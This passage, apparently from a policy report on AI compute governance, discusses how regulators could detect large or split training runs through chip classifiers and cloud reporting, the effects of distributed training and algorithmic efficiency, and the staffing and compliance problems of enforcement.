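Classifying chips as a group can help detect large training runs. If 1,000 chips are working on one job, the classifier should flag about 989 of them if the job is training and about 31 if it is something else. That difference would be impossible to miss if each chip's errors were independent. But all 1,000 chips are running the same program, so if the classifier mislabels it on one chip, it may mislabel it on all of them.

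A follow-up audit avoids this problem because it uses different evidence. The cloud company's bill, for example, clears the hospital regardless of how the classifier labels its power readings. But auditing flagged chips doesn't find the violations that the classifier missed. To estimate how many it missed, the regulator would also have to audit a random sample of unflagged chips.

If the law made owners switch off every flagged chip until an inspector had cleared it, the regulator would shut down more than 3,000 compliant chips to stop ten that broke the rules. A flag this unreliable can justify questioning the owner, but it hardly justifies a penalty.

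### Training runs in many pieces

The violations discussed so far take place on chips that one company could identify. A developer could instead divide a training run among several cloud companies, so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. The developer might run the parts one after another or at the same time. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, a term borrowed from banking, where people split a large transaction into small ones to avoid a report.

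Seferis and Fist think regulators could detect a training run split among cloud companies by combining the companies' reports. Each company would report its large jobs to a central body, using a code in place of the customer's name. Suppose a developer splits a run of 10²⁵ FLOP equally among five companies. Each company sees a job of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Because the five jobs have the same code, the central body can add them up.

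Their argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies are able to host the training of a frontier model.
- These companies can record how much computation a job uses, how much data moves between its servers and how much enters or leaves the data centre.
- They check who their customers are.
- They share reports on large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

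Given the last assumption, Seferis and Fist would consider the reports successful if avoiding detection stretched a secret training run to three years or more, because other developers would have overtaken the model by then. They don't claim that the reports would make secret training impossible.

The technical assumptions are reasonable. Cloud companies already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance. The reporting threshold could also be fairly high. At 10²³ FLOP, a developer would need more than 100 separate identities to hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the hospital's job would still be less than a hundredth of the threshold. Seferis and Fist expect the main difficulty to be political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to exchange the reports.

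The assumption about the number of companies is the weakest. Perhaps fewer than ten can host a whole frontier run, but many more can host part of one. Identity checks may also fail when one party secretly owns several customers, which is why so much of the American export rules concerns parent companies.

How much this matters depends on how well training works when the chips are far apart. Chips in one data centre exchange results about once a second over very fast links. The weights of a model with 72 billion parameters take up about 144 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which would take 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Researchers reduce this delay by letting each site train alone for many steps between exchanges and by compressing what it shares. Seferis and Fist describe experiments that reduced communication about 500-fold with little loss of quality, but these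 used models with up to a billion parameters and only four servers of eight H100s.

Later projects have gone much further. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 across three continents in late 2024. In May 2025 it released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that it had improved by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. A March 2026 report on Covenant-72B describes training the 72-billion-parameter model from scratch over ordinary internet connections, on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

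A standard estimate, which Seferis and Fist also use, is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. For Covenant-72B:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, but only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. It is about eight times what INTELLECT-1 needed for its trillion tokens 16 months earlier. If progress continued at that pace, a run over the internet could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in roughly two years. This crude projection is based on two projects and could easily be wrong in either direction. Both projects were public and had no reason to conceal their internet traffic, so they don't show that anyone could train a model this way in secret.

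Barnett suggests several responses if distributed training becomes good enough to evade a limit. Governments could cap the total memory of unmonitored clusters, which would limit the size of model that each could hold. They could also monitor smaller clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or leave that search to intelligence agencies. Barnett accepts that a skilled adversary might evade the internet providers. Watching everyone's traffic would also raise the privacy questions that European courts considered in the data-retention cases.

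### When the same ability needs less computation

Smaller runs are easier to divide, and better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation each year. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls each year to between a third and a sixtieth of the previous year's. This range is so wide that any forecast depends heavily on the figure chosen.

The table assumes the slowest of these rates. It shows how long one server like the hospital's, with eight H100s at 40 percent utilisation, would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today.

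| Years from now | FLOP needed | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 99 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.7 years |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 5 months |

At the fastest rate, the server would need 20 months after one year of progress and only ten days after two.

If the regulator leaves its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, then after the first year developers can build an equally capable model without reporting it. If it lowers the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, it will be asking for reports from single servers within about five years, and eventually from home computers. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to avoid that choice by restricting research into better algorithms.

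A fixed threshold still covers the newest and most capable models, because developers spend more on computation each year. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, up from hardly any two years earlier. But the threshold gradually stops covering models that match the leading models of a few years ago.

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, is about governments that want to prevent such models altogether. Peter Barnett of MIRI asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later decided they had to. He classifies 15 developments by how hard each would be to undo. Governments could reverse a failure of on-chip monitoring, but he thinks making people forget a more efficient algorithm would be almost impossible. If dangerous models eventually needed only one consumer GPU, limits on computing power would probably stop working.

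Barnett is especially concerned that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. If a reporting scheme detected a dangerous training run only after it ended, it would be too late to contain the model. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, before they know whether they will need to restrict anything.

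There is good reason to doubt the most alarming version of this forecast. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the efficiency gains they could explain depended on scale, with large gains for big models and much smaller gains for small ones. If that continues, small machines will catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

Another objection is that better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that these developers will probably be the first to discover any new dangerous ability, which would give society some time to prepare before others could copy it. A regulator that watched the largest clusters would learn of the danger at the start of that period, which is a strong argument for a high threshold. The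 argument is weaker if no good defence exists by the time the ability spreads.

As training gets cheaper, Narayanan and Kapoor would improve defences instead of tightening restrictions. Barnett concedes that his measures are less useful to governments that would accept less certainty, for example by relying on legal liability. The disagreement is mostly about how bad a single failure could be. A scheme that catches 99 percent of large training runs would be excellent for most purposes, but it isn't good enough if one unreported model could cause a catastrophe.

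### Staff, money and willing participants

Enforcing even a high threshold takes people. In the earlier example, the classifier produced about 3,070 flags from one check of 100,000 chips. Monthly checks would produce almost 37,000 flags a year, which would take 37 inspectors at Shavit's assumed rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year. A stock of 15 million chips would take about 5,500 inspectors, almost 20 times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. If cloud bills were enough to dismiss 95 percent of the flags, about 280 inspectors could handle the rest. Whether the scheme is affordable therefore depends much more on finding cheap ways to dismiss false alarms than on slightly improving the classifier.

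BIS and the European Commission's AI Office could read a few dozen reports from large developers, but they are too small to follow up thousands of flags a month. BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 for all its work on export controls, which cover far more than AI chips, and only one export control officer for the whole of South-East Asia and Australia. The AI Office had about 125 staff that year.

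Companies will help with reporting if they get something in return. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a base in Malaysia, complained to Martin in an interview that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips. An operator that wants approval to buy more chips has a reason to report the ones it already has. The incentive is much weaker for an operator that has enough chips or buys them from smugglers.

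Russia's register of cryptocurrency miners shows how many operators may not register when they gain little from it. Mining resembles AI computing in the ways that matter to an inspector, because it uses large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Since November 2024, companies and sole traders that mine have had to join a register run by the tax service and declare what they produce. Individuals can mine without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month. The hospital's server would use about 7,400 kilowatt-hours if it ran for a whole month.

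In June 2025, Russia's deputy finance minister, Ivan Chebeskov, said that only about 30 percent of cryptocurrency miners had registered. The figure is rough because nobody has a full count of unregistered miners. Registered miners have to pay tax on their income, and some regions have banned mining to save electricity, so many operators had good reasons to stay hidden. A company with 20,000 AI chips couldn't hide as easily, because it needs a large building, a grid connection and a supplier. The Russian experience is a better guide to what would happen if owners of a few dozen chips had to report.

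The United States had trouble getting reports even from a short list of known companies. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, ordered 82 cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. It estimated that mining used between 0.6 and 2.3 percent of the country's electricity, and wanted a more precise figure. To save time, it used an emergency procedure to skip the usual public consultation.

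The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in February. They argued that there was no emergency and that the survey demanded confidential information. A federal judge temporarily stopped the EIA from collecting the data. On 1 March the agency agreed to end the emergency survey, destroy any answers it had received and consult the public before trying again. The court never ruled that the government couldn't ask miners about their electricity. A regulator of AI chips could avoid the same defeat by consulting the public first, but nobody would have to report anything during the months of consultation.
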